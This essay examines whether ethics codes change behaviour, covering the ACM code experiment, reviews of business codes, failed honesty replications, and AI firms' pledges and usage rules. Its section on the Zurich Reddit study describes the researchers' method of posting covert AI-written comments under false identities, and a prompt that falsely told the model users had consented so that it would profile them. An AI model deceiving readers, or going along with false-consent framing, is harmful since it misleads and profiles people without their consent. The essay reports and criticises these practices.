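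The researchers took most of their dilemmas from a forum where programmers ask each other for advice, choosing subjects such as intellectual property, honesty to customers and the duty to report problems. They added some from a 1998 experiment on business students, which had found no significant effect of a code. They tested 21 dilemmas on nine graduate students and kept 11, preferring those on which the students disagreed, because a code adds little when the right answer is obvious.

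Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Click records showed that all but two of the students had looked at the material, and excluding those two did not change the result. The researchers did not track the professionals' clicks, for privacy reasons, so some of them may have skipped the code.

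The table gives the share of participants who chose the first of the two actions in six of the dilemmas, calculated from the published counts.

| Dilemma | Professionals, code (49) | Professionals, control (56) | Students, code (29) | Students, control (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software that evades a test | 43% | 38% | 17% | 21% |
| Taking data home on a personal drive | 10% | 11% | 0% | 3% |
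| Honesty to a customer | 51% | 48% | 41% | 38% |
| Intellectual property | 71% | 50% | 45% | 47% |
| Responsibility to report | 71% | 59% | 79% | 68% |
| Collecting user data | 31% | 39% | 28% | 44% |

In the first two rows, the first action is the dubious one. The other rows label the actions only A and B, so the counts do not show which group chose better.

The largest gap, 21 points among professionals on intellectual property, would have been significant if it had been the only comparison (p is about 0.02). But with 11 independent comparisons, there is a 43% chance of at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold even if the code has no effect, and the researchers corrected for this. The students showed no such gap, which also suggests chance. The last two rows are harder to attribute to chance because the gaps were in the same direction for students and professionals on both, at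 about 12 points when the two samples are combined. This could be a small effect of the code or a coincidence, and the experiment had too few participants to tell which.

### How large an effect it could have missed

The chance that an experiment will detect a real effect is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With 49 and 56 professionals in the two groups, and answers split about evenly between two options, the smallest gap that a single comparison would detect that reliably is

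(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.25/49 + 0.25/56) ≈ 0.27

or 27 percentage points. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold for significance, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly divided. For the students the gap is 35 points. The correction for 11 comparisons makes both figures worse. If the code had affected only one dilemma, the gap among professionals would have had to be about 36 points.

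Few people would expect a page of text to change the decisions of 27 developers in every 100. A cut from 40% to 30% in the share willing to write test-evading software would be a good return on a document that costs almost nothing to send, but an experiment of this size would detect it less than one time in five. The share willing to write the software was 5 points higher among the professionals who saw the code. The margin of error is about 19 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 13-point cut to a 24-point rise.

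Detecting a 10-point effect on one dilemma would take about 390 people in each group. McNamara and colleagues could also have detected smaller effects with the same participants by combining each person's 11 answers into a score. The detectable gap among professionals would shrink to about 8 points if a person's answers were unrelated to each other, and would be about 12 with a modest correlation of 0.1. But they would have had to decide in advance which action in each dilemma was ethical, which is awkward because they had chosen dilemmas that people disagreed about.

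The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is therefore too strong. In the release, Murphy-Hill says more accurately that the team was "unable to find any effect".

The result is even harder to interpret because the control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compares a code with a general appeal rather than with no message. If the appeal had already made people more careful, the code would have had less additional effect. A 1979 experiment by Hegarty and Sims suggests that such appeals can work. They gave 165 business students a simulated decision about paying a kickback. Students who had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour behaved more ethically than students whose letter did not mention ethics.

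The comparison is still useful to a professional association. Nearly every profession already claims high standards, and an association can learn from the comparison whether a detailed code adds anything to that claim. A third group that heard nothing about ethics would have shown whether the claim itself does any good.

### Students who remembered Volkswagen

One result in the ACM experiment was significant, but it was unrelated to the code. The test-evading dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to keep their emissions within the limits only when they detected an official test. After the 11 dilemmas, participants could mention any news story they had recognised, and 19 students and one professional named the scandal. None of those 19 students had chosen to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students, a figure inferred from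 the counts (p = .013).

McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from scandals than from codes, which fits Lichtenberg's argument for specific wording. But Anandayuvaraj (2022), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, points out that their sample was very small. McNamara and colleagues also did not randomly assign who knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow news about their future profession may be more conscientious to begin with.

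The professionals' answers also cast doubt on using mentions of the scandal to measure who knew about it. Forty-two of the 105 chose to write the software, and only one mentioned the scandal. It is hard to believe that only one had heard of it, since it had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion and most of them were over 40. Whether people mentioned it probably depended on something else, such as whether they noticed the resemblance or took the trouble to answer an optional question. Researchers could test whether knowing about the scandal changes decisions by giving a randomly chosen half of the participants a short account of it first.

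### What reviews of codes found

Other experiments with simulated decisions have produced results more favorable to codes. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no significant effect. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, a 2008 paper by Kaptein and Schwartz, reviewed a larger set of 79 studies on the codes that companies write for their own staff.

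| Finding | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Codes were effective | 28 | 35% |
| The effect was weak | 13 | 16% |
| No significant effect | 26 | 33% |
| Mixed results | 11 | 14% |
| Codes were counterproductive | 1 | 1% |

If codes never worked, only about one study in 40 should find a significant benefit by chance. More did, so either some codes work or some methods overstate their benefits, and Kaptein and Schwartz give good reasons to suspect the methods. About 61% of the studies asked people for their impressions of practice, and such surveys tend to give favourable results. In one, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their company's code. Only four studies used more or less objective data, such as records of misconduct.

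The count is also questionable. One study from 1987 appears under three headings and another under two, so there are 76 separate studies. The positive results include a survey of accountants and controllers who, according to the review itself, saw no improvement in behaviour from having a code. Journals may also be more willing to publish positive results, which would inflate the top row.

Kaptein and Schwartz have a different objection to experiments like the ACM one. They call it simplistic to test people immediately after they have read a code, because a company needs time to build a code into its routines. One of the few studies to follow a code over time, which Kaptein co-wrote, found that damage to company vehicles at Schiphol airport in Amsterdam fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. The study measured conduct, but it had no comparison group, so drivers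 may have been more careful for other reasons. Kaptein was a director at KPMG Integrity, where he had helped more than 40 companies develop codes.

### Having a code and enforcing it

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled three decades of research on unethical decisions at work. It found no detectable effect of merely having a code, but people made fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced one. However, another meta-analysis, on corporate crime, found that codes themselves had a positive effect, as did enforcement and support from top management.

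*Good apples in good barrels* notes that the evidence for enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a thesis from the Australian National University, says that across the whole field many of the original studies are poor and meta-analyses are few. Most of the studies that Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed also relied on employees' opinions, which is a problem because an employee who admires her company is likely to rate both its enforcement and its conduct highly, even if neither affects the other.

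Experiments avoid this problem, and one is directly relevant to unenforced codes. Laczniak and Inderrieden (1987) had students work through a simulated in-tray of business decisions. According to Kaptein and Schwartz, the results suggested that codes had an effect only when backed by sanctions. The students faced no real penalties, so the threat of a sanction may have worked mainly by convincing them that the company took its code seriously.

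Other research supports that interpretation. The main result of *Good apples in good barrels* is that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If enforcement worked only through fear of punishment, one might expect the opposite, since conscientious people need the least deterring. Smith School of Business' *Building a pipeline of ethical leaders* describes research by Maerz and Stackhouse in which employees already inclined to honesty respond to ethical cues at work. Maerz argues that people regulate themselves better in a system they find fair than when they are "simply afraid of punishment".

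In the deterrence condition, a visible sanction may therefore raise both the expected penalty and C, the burden of a bad conscience. The Public Relations Society of America held its tribunals in secret, so they are unlikely to have had this effect on other members.

Management support seems to matter at least as much as a code's text. Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, modelled observed misconduct using the existence of a code, its content, how often and how well companies communicated it, and how far senior and local managers supported it. Together these factors explained 32% of the unethical behaviour, while having a code explained very little. Kaptein also found that codes could do harm in some conditions. In the single negative study in the 2008 review, the Ethics Resource Center (1994) similarly found that employees thought worse of their workplace's ethics when a code came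 without other support, and better of them when the company also provided training and an ethics office.

These findings are about companies, where managers see their staff every day. A professional association usually has only its code, a newsletter and perhaps an annual conference, so it may be unable to do most of what works inside a well-run company.

### Reminders of morality

Lichtenberg argued that a code can remind people of standards they already hold. In 2008 the behavioural researchers Mazar, Amir and Ariely published an experiment that seemed to show that such a reminder could be powerful. Half of the 229 participants first tried to list the Ten Commandments, while the other half listed ten books they had read in high school. They then looked for pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in a series of grids. Two participants, drawn at random, would receive $10 for each grid they reported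 solving. Some handed in their grids with the answers, while others tore the page out and kept it, which let them exaggerate how many they had solved.

Among people who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids, and those who had recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77. People who could not cheat solved about 3.1 with either list. The reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 1,600 times by April 2018, and it contributed to policy recommendations for President Obama.

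Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using methods they had published in advance and the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis, which covered 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. Even a reduction of 0.09 grids would be only about a sixteenth of the original effect. The reminder had no greater effect in laboratories with more religious participants.

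The replication is weaker evidence about reminders in general, because there was almost no cheating for a reminder to reduce. Among people who had listed books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who could not, compared with 1.16 in the original. People also had little to gain from cheating. With two winners among 200 people, each extra grid was worth an average of 10 cents, whereas a consultant might earn thousands of dollars from a fake account. In 2024 the journal that published the 2008 paper issued an expression of concern about "the replicability of the results", according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*.

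### Signing at the top of the form

In a second famous result, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported in 2012 that people were more honest if they signed a statement of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of an American car insurer reported their odometer mileage. Governments spent time and money applying the idea.

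All five researchers came to doubt their original finding after Kristal, Whillans and Bazerman repeatedly failed to reproduce it. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six studies with 5,794 people. Moving the signature made no difference in any of them, including a direct replication of the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. Between 23% and 56% of people in the comparison groups cheated, so this time there was plenty of cheating to prevent.

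The paper also reported that, before the experiment began, customers assigned to sign at the bottom had driven about 15,000 miles more, on average, than those assigned to sign at the top. Random assignment of 13,488 people should not produce such a gap. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks published behavioural research, presented evidence that the field data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the original paper. The bloggers did not claim to know for sure who was responsible. In 2023 their post *Clusterfake* also challenged the data from the first laboratory experiment.

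Field trials have also produced little evidence that signatures have an effect. Kristal and colleagues cite a trial in which a British local authority moved the signature on a tax form and found no significant difference, and another in Guatemala in which an extra signature prompt did not increase tax collection. In an American trial, vendors reportedly declared more sales after officials added a signature to the form, but the report gave no statistical details.

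None of this shows that promises are useless. Kristal and colleagues stress that they tested where people sign, not whether oaths and honour codes work. Several other laboratory studies have found that people who make an honesty pledge before a task cheat less than people who don't. These are the most encouraging results for unenforced codes, because a pledge is a commitment, while the ACM experiment only showed people a text. But participants in these studies pledge minutes before they are tempted to cheat, whereas a political consultant who signs the American Association of Political Consultants' code once a year may get the chance to make a deepfake ten months later.

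### From answers to conduct

McNamara and colleagues had little choice but to measure intentions, because some of the software researchers they interviewed before the experiment seemed uncomfortable discussing ethical decisions they had faced themselves. Asking about imaginary cases is common in this field and allows a fair comparison of two groups, but people answering a questionnaire don't risk losing a client or a job, as they might when making the same choice at work.

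The Volkswagen case illustrates the difference. Some engineers at the company objected to the cheating software, but they complained to management, not to the authorities, and it sold the cars. Those engineers would presumably have given the right answer to the dilemma, as would Robert Lund, the engineer who initially opposed the Challenger launch.

In an older experiment, Ford and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine that their immediate boss wanted them to sign a report with a false profit figure and destroy the real one. Half were told that the company's code protected anyone who told the boss's superior the truth, and the other half that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%, and Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that the manager's influence was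 greater than the code's. On either interpretation, the code had little effect on whether people would obey the boss.

Intentions may also mislead in the other direction. Kish-Gephart and colleagues unexpectedly found that several factors they studied predicted unethical behaviour better than they predicted unethical intentions. They suggest that some people act on an "ethical impulse" rather than a calculation. If so, questionnaires about intentions could understate the influence of workplace pressures and habits. A code that people consult while deliberating would then have the least effect on impulsive decisions.

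A questionnaire also leaves out some of the ways an unenforced code might work. Participants answered alone, with no employer pressing them, no colleague to back up a refusal, and no client or journalist to hold them to the code afterwards. The experiments therefore test only whether reading a code raises C or teaches people what counts as wrong.

Showing people a general code just before they decide probably does not change their choices much, and a brief moral reminder probably does nothing when little is at stake. Recent scandals, specific examples and pledges seem more likely to influence decisions, but only pledges have experimental support, all of it from the laboratory. Enforcement and managers' support are linked to better conduct, though the studies cannot fully separate their effects from those of other features of well-run companies.

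The same doubts apply to ethics guidelines for AI. Murphy-Hill named the appropriate use of AI as a choice that developers would face, but the six categories in the ACM experiment did not include it. The Public Relations Society of America could test its own AI guide cheaply by sending it to a randomly chosen half of 800 volunteers. Six months later, it could ask all of them for a short campaign proposal, without mentioning ethics. Independent judges who did not know who had received the guide could count how many proposals disclosed the use of AI. A sample of 800 would be enough to detect a 10-point difference between the groups, and the test would measure something closer to actual work than a choice between A and B.

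## The University of Zurich's covert AI experiment on Reddit

University researchers have their own ethics codes. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team studying AI persuasion broke the rules of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, by secretly posting AI-written comments there. An ethics committee had advised the team to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. Almost all the consequences the researchers faced came after the deception had ended.

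### How the experiment worked

People on r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of people changing their minds. The team's unsigned draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how the researchers used that record.

The team's software picked out new posts that a language model could answer without recent knowledge and assigned each at random to one of three treatments:

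- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** another model first read up to 100 of the author's past posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models then used this profile in the reply.
- **Community-trained:** the reply came from a model that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas.

Each time, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model chose one through knockout rounds. An account posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* showed that the instructions for profiling users falsely told the model that the users "have provided informed consent". The team presumably added this so that the model would not refuse.

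The researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them, which hid their comments from other users, according to the Washington Post story *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The other 13 kept posting, making 10 to 15 comments a day in total. The moderators put the total for the experiment at about 1,700 comments, but the archive they later released holds 1,532.

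Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify the archived comments and found that 43% claimed an identity or personal experience of this kind.

The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers admitted breaking that rule. A moderator said they also broke Reddit's own rule against deceptive impersonation (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)).

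### How persuasive the comments were

| Comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-trained AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The team concluded that its AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the random assignment was only among the three AI treatments. The human baseline includes every direct reply to a post, even hasty ones, and the software chose which posts to answer. The researchers said their results held after they adjusted for how quickly the AI replied. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments, and its personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile. This test is fairer, though the users answered different posts.

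The team also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts it had answered, because those posts later disappeared from the forum. If posters who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high. The researchers did not report whether they had treated the human baseline the same way.

The experiment also cannot separate the strength of the AI's arguments from the effect of its false identities. A reply from someone who claims to have counselled trauma victims carries weight that the same argument from a chatbot would not.

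Profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, seems to have added little. The personalised replies did about one percentage point better than the generic ones. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is about eight points.

### What the ethics committee advised

According to the draft paper, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university described a more qualified opinion. The committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024, as one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values. It called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets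 warning* (2025).

The researchers did not have to take this advice. Swiss law requires prior approval only for research on diseases or on the human body. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) requires approval from the canton's ethics commission for a study that scans people's brains while they decide what to buy, but not for one that films people with a hidden camera.

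For studies outside that law, the faculty's committee gives an opinion when a project leader asks for one. Under its rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), it can judge a study acceptable, acceptable on conditions or unacceptable. Compliance with the American Psychological Association's code is one test of whether a study is ethical, but the rules provide no penalty for a researcher who ignores the committee's opinion, so the code was unenforced in this faculty.

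After the committee's review, the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalised replies without seeking new approval, according to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit. It is unclear whether the rules required them to reapply. A project leader "should" do so if a change means that a question on the faculty's ethics checklist can no longer be answered with a clear "no". The study already deceived people without their consent, so the answers to the most relevant questions were presumably "yes" from the start, and personalising the replies might not have triggered a new application.

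### What followed

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the forum's moderators about it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but refused the request, saying it had no power to do so. It added that the project offered important insights and that the risks to users were "minimal".

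The moderators told the forum about the experiment on 26 April. Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers. By 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish. They also apologised to the forum's users and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

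Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling but had not yet opened a formal investigation. The university declined to name the researchers, citing privacy. Their penalty was therefore close to a private reprimand, although the offence was widely known.

The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments took place. The faculty's current self-assessment form, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform whose members take part. According to its notes, this often requires working with the community's representatives. But researchers may depart from a platform's rules if they weigh and justify the departure, and a "yes" to any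 question leads only to a recommendation to apply to the committee. A team that skipped the committee would still break no binding rule on review.

The committee's guidance for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), is firmer about what happens afterwards. Researchers must tell people about a deception immediately after collecting the data and, if they collected it covertly, get each person's written consent to use it. The Reddit team would have met neither requirement. Forum members learned about the experiment from the moderators, who had known for 40 days.

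### Was the deception necessary?

Swiss psychologists' guidelines, which the faculty's rules also adopt, allow deception only if the expected benefit outweighs the deception and no method without deception would answer the question. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) quotes this test, and the researchers tried to meet both conditions in their defence.

The researchers argued that deception was necessary because volunteers who know they are in an experiment behave differently from people who are unaware that anyone is trying to persuade them, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors". They said the committee had accepted that prior consent was impractical. They also argued that the study was beneficial because covert AI persuasion is dangerous, and that it did little harm. They said they had read every comment before posting it, and that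 their 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible compared with the forum's 7,000.

Later research weakens the first argument by showing that people can consent to a study without knowing exactly when or how it will try to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants gave informed consent but did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot covertly argued against enrolled participants' views for two months. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without experimenting on the forum's users.

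None of these designs shows how strangers respond to AI in a public argument they started. The researchers may have been right that they needed unsuspecting users to study that narrower question, but they could still have asked the moderators, who have helped with many other studies. The moderators say they would have declined. Expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask, since the forum's rules existed to let its members refuse this kind of experiment.

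On the second argument, Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told the Post that high social value can justify deception in research, but that this case showed why researchers should involve the communities they study. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst took a stricter view of consent in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She said that study participants provide a service, so researchers must inform them of the risks even when those are low.

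The researchers' count of comments also doesn't measure the main harm. Fifteen comments among 7,000 is about 0.2%, but members could not tell which comments came from AI. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, had joined because the forum seemed a "safe human place". He felt violated, though he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

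Reddit says it improved its detection tools because of the experiment, and Jaidka and Ahmed could study the archived comments. But the Zurich researchers withdrew their paper, and so gave up much of the benefit that was supposed to justify the deception.

### Which restraints acted, and when

| Restraint | When it acted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's advice to follow the platform's rules | Seven months before the first comment | The researchers broke the rules anyway |
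| Forum's ban on undisclosed AI | In force throughout | None, since the researchers knowingly broke it |
| Reddit's detection of suspicious accounts | First two weeks | Hid 21 of 34 accounts |
| Moderators' complaint | After the experiment | Formal warning, with publication still allowed |
| Publicity and Reddit's legal demands | Five to six weeks after the researchers told the moderators | The researchers dropped the paper |

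Reddit's detection was the only restraint that interfered with the deception while it was going on, and it missed 13 accounts for months. According to the draft, no forum member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

The complaint alone led to a warning that did the unnamed investigator little harm, but the researchers lost the publication within three days of the story becoming public. In the deterrence condition, outside exposure (q × R) had a much larger effect than the university's own sanction.

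The experiment came to light, however, because the researchers had planned from the start to reveal it once it ended. A marketing firm or political campaign running the same software would have no reason to disclose it. Its comments would probably go unnoticed unless Reddit's filters caught them, and it would have no paper to withdraw.

### What a binding review would have changed

If the committee's advice had been binding, it would have prevented the experiment as designed. The researchers could not hide their use of AI while fully complying with the platform's rules, and the moderators would not have given them an exemption.

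But a committee that could forbid the study might have worried more about losing the results and given different advice. The university later described the insights as important and the risks as minimal, which suggests that a binding review could have ended in approval. Such a review would also have covered only the plan that the committee saw. To catch the later switch to profiling, the university would have needed a clear rule that researchers resubmit changed plans, and someone to check that they did.

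Journals could achieve part of the same effect without a new law. The university's policy notes that publishers often ask for ethics approval, and the Zurich draft simply stated that the study had it. An editor who asked for the committee's written opinion would have seen the advice about the platform's rules and could have asked why the researchers ignored it. That check also comes after the deception, but researchers who expected it would have had a reason to follow the advice beforehand.

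## AI companies' pledges and rules on persuasion

The Zurich team generated its comments with language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which forbade users to pass off AI text as human writing. The rule did not stop the experiment. Still, unlike most professional associations, AI companies can see how customers use their products and can cut off their access. The companies have also made promises about their own conduct, but hardly anyone has similar power over them.

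### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. None of the commitments dealt specifically with persuasion. The closest were promises to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images and to prioritise research on risks to society. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

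In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

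OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief could use them to run the model without its maker's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse.

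The average score for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but this overstates the industry's performance. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they received full marks without having anything to mark. The other eight averaged 84%.

A score of zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence of compliance. The companies promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. In other places the scoring was lenient. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

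The scores also do not show what the commitments changed. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have a marketing reason to do that even without a pledge. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the first group included the companies that already had the largest safety teams. Scoring the same companies on what they had published by June 2023 would give a rough baseline.

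### The Munich accord

The second joint pledge dealt directly with deception. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies promised "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated election fakes, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and their number later grew to 27.

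The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake a candidate or official, or that misinform people about how to vote. It does not cover written text, so a network of AI accounts arguing with voters would fall outside it. It also excludes products sold mainly to businesses. The eight steps ran only "through 2024", and many commit companies to very little. For example, signatories would be "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels "as appropriate", and "seeking to" detect fakes on their platforms.

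One of the eight steps was transparency, which a company could meet for instance by publishing its policies or telling the public about its other work under the accord. The signatories set no deadline or common measure and required no audit. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable".

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies had done. The companies had been given three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published progress updates that September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December.

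About 85% of the companies answered the senator, but fewer than half answered either of the other requests. Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok answered all three. The average report addressed about two-thirds of the eight steps.

The reviewers accepted the companies' own accounts, so their ratings measure reporting more than conduct. In their appendix, Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), Google got a full mark for public education based on its letter to Warner, which mentioned €25 million for media literacy. It got only a partial mark for its vaguer update on the accord's website. Nearly two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had not filed a report.

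The review cannot show whether the accord kept any deepfake out of the 2024 elections. It does show that many companies broke the promise that was easiest to keep, since answering a letter about their own work takes little effort. By the time American campaigns were running AI-generated attack ads in 2026, the companies' Munich commitments had lapsed.

### What companies forbid their customers

The companies' own usage rules are more specific than their joint pledges and have no end date. The table compares the current rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with Meta's 2024 policy for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download.

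| Company | Impersonation | Covert influence | Political campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, as is using a real person's likeness without consent in ways that could pass as authentic | Deceit, fake comments and astroturfing banned | Campaign messages at scale, voter targeting and lobbying banned |
| Anthropic | Banned, as are bots that pose as human; disclosed parody allowed | Hidden sponsorship, fake outlets and tools for such campaigns banned | Allowed unless deceptive or disruptive |
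| Google | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Claiming that AI content is purely human work banned if meant to deceive | No general ban |
| Meta (Llama 3) | Banned without consent | Disinformation and fake engagement banned | No general ban |

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on covert influence. It forbids concealing who sponsors content meant to influence the public, which would have covered Edelman's Walmart blog if AI had written it. It also forbids customers to sell covert influence campaigns or to plant misleading websites for search engines and chatbots to draw on. Another clause bans products that impair people's decisions with "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques", which include the subliminal advertising Vicary claimed to have invented.

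Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter, and its rules on impersonation and misleading claims apply only when the user means to deceive. Like the political consultants' definition of a deepfake, this wording makes a breach depend on intent, which is hard to prove.

The companies disagree most about campaigning. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bans "political campaigning" without qualification, but the company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows the ban to messages produced or distributed at scale. A candidate may use ChatGPT to draft a speech she will deliver herself, but her staff may not use it to write campaign emails for different groups of voters, even if a person checks each email, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. OpenAI says it restricts campaigning to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

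Anthropic started from a similar position. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes a ban on all campaigning and lobbying. The company dropped the ban in August 2025 because, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025), users had found it an obstacle to policy research, civic education and political writing. It said it would still prohibit deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. The section on democratic processes in its current policy bans deception in detail but no longer lists targeting.

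OpenAI's approach forbids some honest work, such as a local candidate's newsletter, but a reviewer can usually recognise a mass campaign email without knowing whether its claims are true. Anthropic's approach allows the honest newsletter, but its staff must judge what is misleading, which is much harder to do across thousands of customers.

All three companies can make exceptions to their rules without an outsider's agreement. OpenAI can approve specific partners for uses it otherwise bans, Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with certain governments, and Google may waive its rules where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm.

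Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found nothing in Meta's election statement about safeguards for its own AI models, although the company did describe how it labels AI content on its platforms. He found no clear election policy at xAI, whose chatbot Grok reportedly endorses candidates on request.

### Detecting breaches

Each company polices its own customers. OpenAI has an investigations team that looks for covert influence operations, and Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a threat intelligence team. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, describes automated systems backed by human reviewers, and restrictions for users who repeatedly break the rules. OpenAI and Google let users appeal.

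This arrangement should raise r, the chance that somebody notices a breach, because the company that supplied the text can see the customer's instructions and the hundred other comments the customer ordered, while readers of a fake comment see only that comment.

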